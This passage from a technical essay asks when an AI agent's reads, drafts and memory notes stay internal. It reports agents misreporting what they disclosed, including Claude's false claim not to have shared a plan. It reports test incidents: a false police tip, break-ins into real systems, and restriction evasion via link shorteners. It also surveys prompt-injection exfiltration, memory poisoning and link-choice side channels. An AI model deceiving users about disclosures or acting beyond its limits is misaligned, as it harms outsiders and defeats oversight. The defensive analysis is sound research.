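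A checker can learn much less about a remote server. As Li and Gao explain, the user's settings contain only its web address. The operator may publish source code, but the checker can't tell from it whether the operator runs that version or will still be running it tomorrow. Local tools have the same problem whenever they call an outside service, and nearly half of the sensitive operations that Shi and colleagues found were network calls. A code check can show that the weather tool sends a city's name to an analytics company, but not whether the company deletes the name, sells it or passes it on. This limit affects a growing share of the registry, where Afsar found that servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the total between 14 July and 22 August 2026.

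*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence for services whose code outsiders cannot inspect, including trial runs in a sandbox, tracking of outgoing data, checks on the state a service returns, and comparisons between versions. It also recommends marking uncertain effects as uncertain, which MCP's yes-or-no hints cannot do. A trial run shows only what the tool did during that run, and postmark-mcp would have passed one at version 1.0.15.

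Tracking outgoing data depends less on the provider's honesty. The harness delivers every argument the agent sends to a remote tool, so it can record or block any of them, whatever the tool's description claims. A remote weather service can't leak the disputed invoice if the agent never sent it and the service has no other access to the user's files or accounts.

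## Can an action that only reads affect the outside world?

To read a web page, an agent must send a server a request containing the page's address, including any search terms. Whoever runs the server can also see when the request arrived, which network address it came from and, if the user is logged in, which account made it. The web search in the invoice task therefore reveals the dispute to the search company, yet it needs no approval under OpenClaw's rule or with MCP's read-only hint.

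Opening an email can send information back to the sender. Some emails contain an image stored on the sender's server, and when a mail tool loads the image, the sender can see when the message was opened.

### The web's category of safe requests

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange pages, has long separated reads from other requests. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), defines a type of request as "safe" if the client neither asks for nor expects a change of state on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, while POST, which submits data such as a completed form, may not be.

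Because the definition depends on what the client asks for, a safe request may still have side effects. Most servers log every request, even though the log could fill up and crash the server, and a click on an advertisement often charges the advertiser. The client didn't ask for either effect and so, Fielding writes, "cannot be held accountable for it". That is a sensible way to divide responsibility between two programs that belong to strangers, but it is less useful for deciding what an agent may do without approval. Whoever decides that needs to know what will happen as well as who is responsible.

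Safety in this sense is also unrelated to secrecy. In June 2026, Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, added a type of request called QUERY that carries its search terms in a separate body instead of the page's address. They class it as safe because it doesn't ask to change the data it searches. QUERY can be more private than GET, since servers are more likely to log addresses than bodies. But an agent could put the whole disputed invoice into a QUERY request, which would still be safe by definition.

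The category exists so that programs can fetch pages automatically without doing harm, and this works only if websites respect it. In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by loading pages before the user clicked on them. *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reports that the software company 37signals was blocking it within days. Some customers had complained of deleted accounts, and 37signals found that Web Accelerator was following links that deleted things. Another user was repeatedly logged out of a webmail account, apparently because the software kept loading the "sign out" link.

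Google had tried to prevent this by skipping links that contained a question mark, assuming that links with consequences usually have one. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that a deletion should be behind a button and not a link, but pointed out that many sites don't follow the standard. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, noted that prefetching also bypassed the "are you sure?" prompts that developers had added to such links, and that the standard of the time only recommended against them. Today's standard requires the site's owner to disable such links.

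An approval gate that lets agents fetch any page without review relies on site owners to follow the requirement that fetching a page must not trigger an action. Suppose a supplier's email contains a link labelled "confirm our new bank details". An agent could confirm the details just by opening the link to see where it leads.

### The confinement problem

A server that follows the standard perfectly still receives the request. Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak since Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to its owner. Lampson described three kinds of channel through which the data could escape, and each has an equivalent in an agent's work:

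- A storage channel is something the program writes and its owner later reads, such as a file. The agent's draft in the shared mailbox is one.
- A legitimate channel is a message the program has good reason to send. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, whose amount could encode some of the customer's data. The agent's equivalent is a search query, which the search company needs in order to answer.
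- A covert channel is something nobody intended as a message, such as how heavily the program loads the computer. For an agent, it could be the delay between one page request and the next.

The choice of which link to open is harder to classify. Researchers who study it in agents call it a covert or side channel, but by Lampson's definitions it resembles the bill, his example of a legitimate channel. The site needs the request to deliver the page, and the choice of page also carries information about why the agent wanted it. Lampson was worried about programs that leak on purpose, but an agent can leak just by using what it knows about the user to pick the most relevant page.

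Lampson's surest remedy was to forbid the program from calling any other program, which he considered impractical. A less drastic one was to let the customer determine everything sent through the legitimate and covert channels. The computer would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. The least demanding remedy was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead but that closing the covert ones would slow computers unreasonably.

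### What an agent's choice of page reveals

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether browsing agents reveal private facts through ordinary choices. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent first visits a site where it reads a fact about the user, such as their occupation or subscription plan. It then does a job on a second site, which offers one option for each possible value of that fact and a general option that works equally well. The user has told the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details. Neither site contains planted instructions or asks for the private fact.

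The agents ran on six models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-VL 235B, GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.6. In 7,630 sessions, the agent visited the first site, which put the secret in its context. In another 2,130, the agent went straight to the second site without the secret. Agents with the secret chose the option that matched it 61.1% of the time and the general option 31.2% of the time, while agents without it chose the general option 87.2% of the time.

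An agent might open the page for doctors whatever the user's job is, so Shahriar and colleagues subtracted the rate at which agents without the secret chose the same option. The average difference ranged from 53.4 percentage points for Qwen to 65.7 for GPT-5.6. The researchers also varied the secret and shuffled the order of the options, so a preference for one answer or one position on the page can't explain the result.

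Most rules would count some of the second jobs, such as registering for an event, as external, but others only open a page. In one of these, Claude opened the guide to the user's subscription plan, Premium. It then told the user that it had not shared the plan's name and had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open", but the site's log showed a request for the Premium guide.

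In 34.5% of the sessions where the agent leaked personal information, its final message wrongly stated that it had disclosed none. Instructions also helped less than one might hope. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned, but it still chose the revealing option in 56.7% of them.

Agents sometimes applied the instruction to their choice of link, although few people might regard opening a page for doctors as "telling" a website their job, and many might prefer the specialised page. In 839 of the 840 sessions in which the agent had written down the secret and then chose the general option, it cited the user's privacy in its reasoning. The agents were much better at protecting some facts than others. The difference between sessions with and without the secret was only 2.6 points for the user's bank, but it averaged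 83 points across ten kinds of personal attributes, account settings and links to particular documents or assignments. However, the sites were simple and artificial. On a real site the general page may be less useful, so protecting the secret could disadvantage the user.

### How much a site's operator can learn

The sites in AgentTell offered each agent a single revealing choice. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a site operator who arranges a series of choices to learn as much as possible. They first compared six signals the operator can observe, each with four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

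| What the operator observes | Most information per observation | Correct inferences with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | 1 bit | 89.6% |
| Which of k links the agent opens | log₂ k bits | 93.8% |
| How many requests arrive, out of k possible counts | log₂ k bits | 73.5% |
| The order in which the agent opens m pages | log₂ m! bits | 67.9% |
| How long the agent waits, in b time ranges | log₂ b bits | 58.6% |
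| How much data the agent fetches, in b size ranges | log₂ b bits | 62.4% |

The percentages cover only trials in which the signal appeared, which was nearly all trials for links but only 41.5% for the amount of data.

A bit is the information that halves the number of possibilities. A choice among four equally likely links carries 2 bits (log₂ 4), so ten such choices carry 20 bits, enough to single out one case in about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). This upper limit assumes that the choices are independent, that the operator can connect them to the same user, and that each depends entirely on something the operator wants to know.

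Mistakes reduce the total. If a fraction e of the inferences is wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other options, each choice among k equally likely links carries

log₂ k − H(e) − e log₂(k − 1) bits,

where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) measures the uncertainty about whether an inference is right. At 93.8% accuracy, a choice among four links carries about 1.57 bits, and ten choices carry 15.7, enough to single out one case in about 52,000. Offering more links at once doesn't help the operator. With sixteen, accuracy fell to 50%, which gives only about 1.05 bits per choice. Several short lists therefore reveal more than one long one.

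Liang and colleagues then tested a full attack on four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents used a stored copy of the web to research 500 questions from the StackExchange forums. The operator saw only the requests that reached its own site, which the agents found through links added to other pages. It used these requests to reconstruct the main concepts in the user's question, with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true concepts found, and 1 is perfect. In a check with Codex and GPT-5.5, replacing the agent's choices with random ones cut the score from 0.81 to 0.10, so the information came from the agent's choices.

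The conditions favoured the operator. The links were on pages that agents had already opened in trial runs, and a real operator would seldom have links on so many of the pages an agent opens. The average also leaves out the 6% of runs that produced no usable sequence of choices.

Four existing defences made almost no difference, and none lowered the F1 score by more than 0.03. They separate untrusted text from instructions, filter what enters and leaves tools, block actions that don't serve the user's task, or restrict where sensitive data may flow. Opening a relevant page serves the task and doesn't have to include sensitive text, so these defences are unlikely to block it.

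### The invoice search

The invoice query tells the search company the supplier's name and the clause. The agent could leave out the name and search for the clause in general terms, but its next steps would still reveal something. If it opens one of ten search results, anyone who can see which one it opened gains up to log₂ 10 bits of information, or about 3.3.

The supplier probably has more reason to care than the search company does. If the agent opens the terms and conditions on the supplier's website, the server's log may show that a visitor from the customer's network read the disputed clause. The supplier could then learn, before any reply arrives, that the customer is preparing an argument.

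An employee who looked up the clause by hand would leave the same traces, and most companies accept that risk. But an employee chooses each search and might hesitate to visit the supplier's site, while an agent can make dozens of requests that the user never sees.

### What comes back

Reading a page can also affect the agent itself, because text planted there can redirect its later actions, including its requests. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Silent Egress* with an agent that automatically loads a preview of any link the user mentions. The user asked only for a summary of the page, but the page contained planted instructions for the agent to make a web request containing private data from its context.

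The agent made such a request in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of the successful attacks its answer to the user looked normal. It made no such requests in 120 runs with harmless pages. These figures are better evidence that such attacks can succeed than of how often they do, because the model, qwen2.5:7b, is small and old by current standards, and Lan and colleagues had put the private data directly into its context with few other instructions.

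The experiment shows how two reads can combine to leak data. The agent reads a page that leads it to fetch a second address containing the private data. A gate that allows all fetches would let both requests through. The page could also lead the agent to save a note that a later session acts on, as the supplier's email did.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a list of domains the agent may contact. In Lan and colleagues' tests, such a list blocked the request in all 30 runs. With a warning in the agent's standing instructions, the request still went through in 20 of 30 runs, and marking the page's text as untrusted stopped none. The list works better because the harness enforces it whatever the model does.

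However, attackers can sometimes send data through an allowed site. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) describes how the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant sent a request to an approved address belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, and Microsoft's own servers passed it on. A list also doesn't restrict the agent's choices on an allowed site, such as those in AgentTell, where the user had sent the agent to the second site. It also makes the agent worse at research, since other customers may have discussed the supplier's clause on a forum that nobody thought to add.

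A stricter option is to fix the queries in advance. The company could let the agent run one standard search for reviews of each supplier, whatever the supplier's emails contain. The wording would then reveal nothing about the dispute, although the search company could still see an interest in the supplier. This is close to Lampson's idea of letting the customer determine what enters each channel. A menu of sixteen prepared queries would be more flexible, and each choice would reveal at most 4 bits of information. The drawback of both options is that the agent couldn't search for the disputed clause, which was the reason for searching, unless someone had prepared that query.

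An agent can read more freely from cached copies. In Liang and colleagues' defence, the harness fetches every page linked from the current one, and the agent chooses among the local copies, so outsiders can't see its choice. When the agent needs something else, the harness mixes that request with random ones. On the StackExchange questions, this lowered the F1 score of the operator's guesses from 0.89 to 0.39. The operator still found 91% of the true concepts, but only 29% of its guesses were right, down from 87%. Page fetches rose from 6.5 to 27.9 per question, and the models took about 1.3 times as long.

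Fetching every link also brings back the problem of 2005. If the user is logged in and a site has put "delete" or "sign out" behind an ordinary link, fetching that link will trigger the action. Using a copy downloaded in advance, without the user's login, avoids this. But the copy may be out of date, which matters if the supplier has just changed its terms, and it can't include pages that only the user may see.

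Rate limits restrict how much an agent can reveal through its choices. Five choices among four links carry at most 10 bits, enough to identify one of 1,024 possibilities. But the operator in the StackExchange test needed only about 6.5 rounds per question, so a limit low enough to be effective would also stop an agent from doing much research. Limiting the number of requests also doesn't restrict what each one contains, and a single query can hold a full account number.

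Lan and colleagues reject requiring a person to approve every request because it removes much of the benefit of having an agent, and because users can't easily tell whether a request described as a connection check is genuine. The agent's choice of links would be even harder to judge, since the approval prompt would show only a relevant page on a permitted site.

The sessions without the secret in AgentTell suggest another approach, limiting what the agent knows when it reads. The agent wrote the secret into its notes in 93% of sessions when the first job required using it, but in only about a quarter when the job didn't. Once the secret was in the notes, the agent revealed it more than 80% of the time in both cases. A harness could therefore run the invoice search in a separate session that receives a general description of the clause but never the email. The search would be less precise,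 because the agent in that session couldn't tell which results fit the dispute. To decide when a separate session is worthwhile, the harness needs a record of what the current session has already read, which labels on data can provide but a label on the search tool can't.

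## Are drafts, notes, memory and test environments internal?

After reading, an agent usually writes something, such as a draft, a project file or a note in memory. OpenClaw's rule lets the agent work freely in its own folder, and Claude Code lets it edit project files without review. Both permissions depend on the assumption that text has no outside effect while it stays in a place the user owns. But other people and programs can often read or run what the agent leaves there. Similarly, the operators of a test environment may wrongly believe that nothing done in it can reach anyone outside.

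### Who opens a draft and what runs a file

Most mail services save a draft on the provider's server and copy it to every device where the user is logged in. In a shared document, colleagues can watch the text appear, and if the agent mentions one of them in a comment, the service may email that person. A company's search tool may index the draft, and another employee's assistant could then quote it as the company's position. If the agent schedules a message, it goes out at the set time unless someone stops it.

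In the invoice task, the draft is in a shared mailbox. Suppose the draft contains an offer to pay half of the 48,000 euros. A colleague who mistakes it for a finished reply can send it with one click. The approval gate for outgoing mail wouldn't apply, because the colleague's action doesn't go through the agent's harness.

A file can have effects even if no person reads it. Git can run scripts called hooks when someone commits or pushes. A build system runs the commands in its configuration whenever it compiles or tests a project, a scheduler runs jobs at set times, and a start-up script runs each time the user opens a terminal. An agent can change any of these by writing text to a file, just as it would to correct a spelling mistake. The text later runs with the permissions of whoever triggers it, or of a release server holding passwords the agent never had.

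A harness can require approval for changes to files that are known to run automatically, and Claude Code's classifier already blocks some changes to automated deployments. OpenClaw's current template is weaker. It tells the agent to inspect existing schedulers and start-up files before changing them and to keep their contents by default, which protects existing jobs but doesn't stop the agent from adding new ones. No list of special files can be complete, because almost every source file in a software project eventually runs.

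The template also includes an instruction to update AGENTS.md or one of the agent's skills, which are stored procedures for particular tasks, when the agent learns a lesson. An edit within the agent's own workspace could therefore change the rule about what it has to ask about in its next session.

### What makes an effect deferred

A deferred effect happens in two steps. First, the agent writes something to a store inside the boundary. Later, a trigger causes a person, program or another session to read or run it, and an effect crosses the boundary. That effect would have been different without the write. A gate at the first step can examine only the write, because the external effect doesn't exist yet.

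In the invoice example, the note's deferred effect is the change of account, not the payment itself. The company would have paid the supplier anyway, but without the note it would have sent the money to the old account.

| | Time 1: the agent saves the note | Time 2: the agent pays, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| What an approver would see | A short note about a supplier | A payee, an amount and an account number |
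| What leaves the company | Nothing | The payment |
| Where the number comes from | An email still in the context window | The agent's memory |
| What the approver can't tell | That a later session will rely on the note to pay | That nobody ever verified the number |

Each approver lacks the information that the other one has. (Research on effect types offers a formal test for writes that can't matter to anyone else, and this note would fail it because a later session can read it.)

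*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides memory poisoning, the planting of misleading entries in an agent's memory, into the same two stages. In its example, an agent picks up misleading notes about the user's habits from an email, some code and a shopping page. The notes suggest that the user routinely automates uploads and keeps private files apart from ones meant for publication. When the user later asks the agent to post every line of a text file publicly, it does so without checking, although one line contains a social security number. None of the notes mentions that number, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would have had little reason to object.

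### How often stored text changes later behaviour

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared OpenClaw with Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, using the same model (GPT-OSS-120B) for both. They identified four ways for an entry to get into memory:

- Text that the agent reads tells it to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant.
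- The conversation ends or grows too long, and the agent saves a summary of it.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure, which only Hermes did.

The supplier's bank details would most likely get in through the standing instructions. Summaries are especially hard for an approval gate to handle because the harness starts them when the conversation reaches a limit, so a gate that pauses only the agent's own tool calls might miss them.

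The study had 3,240 test cases. In each, the researchers planted one misleading message in a document, email or other item that the agent handled during an ordinary task. Afterwards, a language model checked whether the agent's memory contained the message. If it did, the researchers made a related request in a new session and checked whether the response reflected the message.

OpenClaw stored the message in 34% of cases, and a stored message influenced the later session 17% of the time. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. About 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes succeeded at both stages, based on multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging the results.

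Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to design. Hermes saves more readily and puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieved memory only when the agent decided to search it. OpenClaw may since have lost part of this advantage. According to its current template, the start-up context may already include recent notes and long-term memory.

The attack most like the supplier's email presents a false statement as an ordinary fact, with no instruction to remember it. Such attempts succeeded at both stages about 0.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. The OpenClaw figure probably understates the risk in the invoice case. In the email and web tests, the researchers labelled the planted text as external data and told the agent not to trust it, which a real harness may not do. A supplier's new bank details are also the kind of fact a good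 bookkeeping assistant would write down.

Such statements are hard to filter out. The best of four existing prompt injection detectors caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like normal content. Adapting that detector to memory attacks didn't help.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, kept the agent the same and varied the memory system. Their main test used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. They planted one text in a tool's output during the first task and then let the agent carry on. Each task began with a fresh context window and whatever the memory system retrieved, and ended with a write to memory. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the results were:

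| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time, so the differences between them arose mostly after storage. Graphiti, for example, sometimes stored the whole text but returned only extracted facts that omitted it.

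Yang and colleagues also distinguish persistence, in which the original entry comes back, from propagation, in which later writes copy the planted text into new entries or previously clean ones. When the planted text came back, the original entry was the only source in 60% to 82% of cases, depending on the system. In the rest, at least one newer entry also carried it. A user who finds and deletes the original entry may therefore leave copies behind.

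In a second round, another model repeatedly rewrote the planted text to make it more effective. The share of runs with at least one affected later task rose to between 30% and 71%. With Graphiti, the agent acted on the text during the first task in only 4 of 93 runs, but during a later task in 28. A session in which nothing goes wrong can therefore still leave harmful text behind. These figures don't mean that any single later task was riskier, because there were many more later tasks than first ones.

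The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 unrelated conversations, as a real assistant's might. In those tests, the agent acted on the text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, at least one task was still affected in 45% of runs.

### Test environments that reach real people

Actions in a test environment can affect the outside world, even though the environment is meant to keep mistakes away from it. On 18 July 2026, during one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted the form, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

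The tests deliberately used live websites, so nobody had mistaken a real page for a copy. Anthropic relied instead on instructions that told the model not to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal details or make destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In effect, they allowed every other action on a stranger's website. The ban on destructive submissions didn't clearly cover a tip, which adds a record and deletes nothing, and MCP's `destructiveHint` has the same gap.

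The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the test, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, groups the cases into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool. In one case, Fortune reports, it submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission, much like sending a reply it had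 only been asked to draft.

The link shorteners make it hard to separate reading from writing, because creating a short link means giving the full address to an outside company, which stores it. If Claude created the links itself, it wrote to an external service to read a page. Anthropic judged that all the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

Tests can also reach outsiders through configuration errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic's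 first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents because it left out a set of tests that had also been online. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately provided an internet connection. The model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

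Checking the network connection could have prevented the four break-ins, because everyone intended those tests to be offline. It would not have prevented the police tip or the incidents in the British test, where the testers wanted the model online but had not adequately restricted what it could do there. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

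### Why agents can't ask about every note

Despite these cases, requiring approval for every write would make agents close to useless. An agent that works for hours has to save intermediate results outside its context window. In MemoryDojo, the agent wrote to memory after every task, and the longest sequences had 60 tasks, so a user would have had to approve up to 60 notes in one sequence, besides any other prompts. Most of the notes would have been harmless, and the user would probably have stopped reading them carefully.

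Many local writes are also easy to reverse. With version control, a user who notices a bad edit can restore the old file in seconds, and OpenClaw tells its agent to prefer the trash folder to permanent deletion.

But restoring a file undoes only the write. In the invoice example, the company has one week to correct the note, and after that it has to recover money from a stranger's bank account. Version control doesn't cover every file either, since Git doesn't track its own hooks folder.

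Someone also has to look at the note during that week. OpenClaw's template recommends a scheduled job every few days in which the agent itself reviews the daily notes, moves lasting facts into long-term memory and removes outdated entries. The agent could easily copy the new bank account into long-term memory as a lasting fact, without the email that explains where it came from. The account number would then look better established than it did before the review.

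### Rules that fall between free writing and constant approval

One compromise is to let the agent write freely and check only when stored text is about to have an external effect. The user gets fewer prompts, each about an action the agent is about to take. This also helps with notes that become dangerous only later or in combination. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MemPoison, in which filters that checked entries as the agent wrote them missed such notes. Anthropic now uses a check of this kind in its tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

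Requiring approval when a draft or file is used works only if the action that uses it passes through the harness. It does when the agent pays an invoice, but not when a colleague sends the draft or a scheduler runs a script. The approver also needs to know where the details of the action came from. For example, the approval prompt for a command that runs a project's tests looks the same whatever the agent has written in the test files.

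If the memory store recorded the source of each entry, the payment prompt could show that the account number came from an unverified email and differed from the one used before. Dash and colleagues recommend recording sources so that a harness can quarantine entries from untrusted sources or give them less weight. OpenClaw's template already has the agent record a date and status for each stored user preference, but not a source. It also has the agent write preferences as commands beginning with words such as "Always" or "Never", so if a planted claim about the user gets into that file, the agent will read it as an order in a later session.

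Keeping the source attached is difficult once the agent starts summarising. MemoryDojo left retrieved memories out of the record it saved after each task, precisely to avoid copying old entries into new ones, but the planted text still spread, presumably through what the agent did and said. A reliable record would have to pass on the sources of everything the agent had read in the session. After a few web searches, nearly every note would then count as untrusted. (Integrity labels, which mark how far to trust data, are a more systematic version of this idea.)

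Expiry dates are simpler but suit only some kinds of information. They make sense for a temporary permission, such as posting updates to a channel during a product launch. But a company needs a supplier's bank details for years, and even a one-month expiry would have left the note in place when the agent paid the invoice. In MemoryDojo's longer sequences, the influence of planted text declined over time in four of the memory systems, but with Letta the agent still acted on it in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. An expiry rule may also delete the original text but leave its copies if they receive new dates.

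A harness could instead keep untrusted content in a separate store. OpenClaw already separates some notes by audience, allowing its agent to load the long-term memory file only in direct chats with the user, not in group chats. This protects the user's secrets from other people, but it doesn't protect the user from false notes, because direct chats, where the file is loaded, are also where the agent is most likely to be asked to make a payment. To prevent fraudulent payments, sessions that can move money would have to load only verified entries.

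Neither memory study tested separate stores or records of origin, so how well they would work has not been measured. In the invoice example, two stores would at least reduce the number of approval requests. The agent could note any bank details it found, but a payment session could use them only after a person had moved them to the trusted store. That person could first check them by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. A company with thousands of suppliers would have to do this often, but much less often than it would have to approve notes if every note needed approval.

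## How do effect types and effect handlers define an internal action?

The note about the supplier's bank account does harm only because a later session can read it. Programming-language researchers apply the same idea to compilers, which may ignore an effect on stored data if nothing outside the code can reach that data. Under this rule, whether an action is internal depends on who can reach the data it touches, and the difference between reading, drafting and sending matters only indirectly.

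### Types that list effects

In most typed languages, every expression has a type, such as number or text, which limits what it can return. Lucassen's MIT doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), proposed that every expression should also have an effect, which lists what it may do to stored data. One aim was to help compilers work out which parts of a program can run at the same time without interfering. Lucassen and his supervisor, David Gifford, published a paper on the idea in 1988.

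Lucassen divides storage into regions. An expression may allocate, read or write data in a region, and an expression that does none of these is pure. In a common notation, the statement

Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε

means that, given the variables listed in Γ, the expression e returns a value of type τ and has no effects beyond those in ε. A sequence of expressions has the type of its last member and the effects of all its members:

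if e₁ ! ε₁, …, eₙ ! εₙ, then (e₁; …; eₙ) ! ε₁ ∪ … ∪ εₙ.

Reading counts as an effect here, even though it changes nothing. Inria's *Safely typing algebraic effects* (2018) defines an expression as having a side effect if its behaviour can depend on its context or modify that context. A compiler that moved a read from before a write to after it could change the program's result.

The invoice task can serve as an example if it is written as a fixed program:

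```
1  email = read_mail("supplier")
2  terms = search_web("late delivery clause")
3  sums  = new_file()
4  write(sums, line_items(email))
5  total = add_up(read(sums))
6  delete(sums)
7  save_draft(reply(total, terms))
8  remember(account(email))
```

Suppose `line_items`, `add_up`, `reply` and `account` are pure. (If a remote language model wrote the reply, line 7 would also send data to the model's provider.) Lucassen's effects cover only storage, so the table adds a "send" effect for data that leaves the machine.

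| Line | Effects | New to the running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read(mailbox) | read(mailbox) |
| 2 | send(search company), read(web) | Both |
| 3 | allocate(scratch) | allocate(scratch) |
| 4 | write(scratch) | write(scratch) |
| 5 | read(scratch) | read(scratch) |
| 6 | write(scratch) | Nothing |
| 7 | write(drafts) | write(drafts) |
| 8 | write(memory) | write(memory) |

The whole program therefore has eight effects. The set doesn't show the order in which they occur or how many times each one occurs. If the program searched the web before it opened the email, it would have the same eight effects, although the query could no longer reveal anything from the email.

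Code that hasn't run yet needs a separate rule. A function that sends an email has no effect until someone calls it. Lucassen records what it would do as a latent effect inside the function's type. The type stays with the function when a program stores it or passes it on, so whoever calls it later can see what it may do. The Git hooks and start-up scripts from the previous section are stored functions without such a type. Writing one has only the effect write(project), which doesn't show what the script will do when it runs.

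Lucassen's rule for choices cautiously gives an expression the effects of both branches, because the compiler can't predict which one will run. For example, "if the account has changed, ask, otherwise pay" has the effects of both asking and paying. An agent is a much harder case, since its model can choose any available tool at every step. To be safe, the type of the whole loop must include every tool's effects, so an agent with a payment tool "may pay" whatever its task. Effect types are therefore more informative about a single tool call, or a plan fixed in advance, than about an agent's whole run.

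Lucassen's language required programmers to write some effects by hand. *Polymorphic type, region and effect inference* (Talpin and Jouvelot, 1992) showed how a compiler for a small language can infer them all. It also proved that, for every program the compiler accepts, the inferred set includes everything the program does to storage when it runs. Shi and colleagues tested MCP tools for the same condition, but they had to rely on a language model's judgement rather than a proof.

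### Effects that nobody outside can notice

Some code changes stored data only as a step in computing a result. For example, a sorting function may copy a list into temporary storage, rearrange the copy and return it, so the function looks pure from outside.

Lucassen's language has an expression, PRIVATE, for such cases. It creates a new region that only the code inside the expression can use. In the thesis's example, the code allocates a cell containing "false", overwrites it with "true", reads the cell and returns the value. Despite these effects, the compiler gives the whole expression the effect PURE. Removing effects in this way is called masking.

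Masking is allowed only if the result contains no reference to the private region. If the code returned the cell itself instead of the value in it, the rest of the program could read or change the cell later. Lucassen has another expression for that case, EXTEND, which hides the reads and writes that happened inside but not the allocation, because the new cell is now part of a region that other code can use.

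Talpin and Jouvelot (1992), in *The type and effect discipline*, state the condition more generally. An effect is observable if its region appears in the types of the surrounding variables or in the type of the result:

observable(ε) = the effects in ε on regions that occur in Γ or τ.

The compiler can discard the remaining effects. The condition amounts to checking whether anything outside could already reach the region or could reach it through the result.

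Haskell, a language whose functions are pure by default, enforces a similar condition through the type of a function called `runST`. Launchbury and Peyton Jones (1994), in *Lazy Functional State Threads*, give it the type

runST : ∀a. (∀s. ST s a) → a.

Here, ST s a is a computation that uses a store s and returns a value of type a. The inner "∀s" requires the computation to work with any store, so it can't depend on anything already being in the store. Every reference to a cell has s in its type. If a computation returned such a reference, its result type would mention s outside the brackets, where s has no meaning, and the compiler would reject the program. Launchbury and Peyton Jones had also considered checking references while the program runs, but found this inefficient and surprisingly hard to get right. Their paper only outlines a proof that the method is safe. *Monadic encapsulation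 of effects*, a later article, contains a proof of type safety for a revised version.

Input and output can't be masked in this system. Launchbury and Peyton Jones treat them as computations on a particular store, called RealWorld, and `runST` accepts only computations that work with any store s. If `runST` accepted them, a function could look pure while its result depended on a file or on what a user typed.

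### A scratch file passes and a memory note fails

These rules were made for variables inside a program, so applying them to an agent's files extends the theory. The natural way to extend it is to treat everything outside the session, including colleagues, other programs and later sessions, as the surrounding program.

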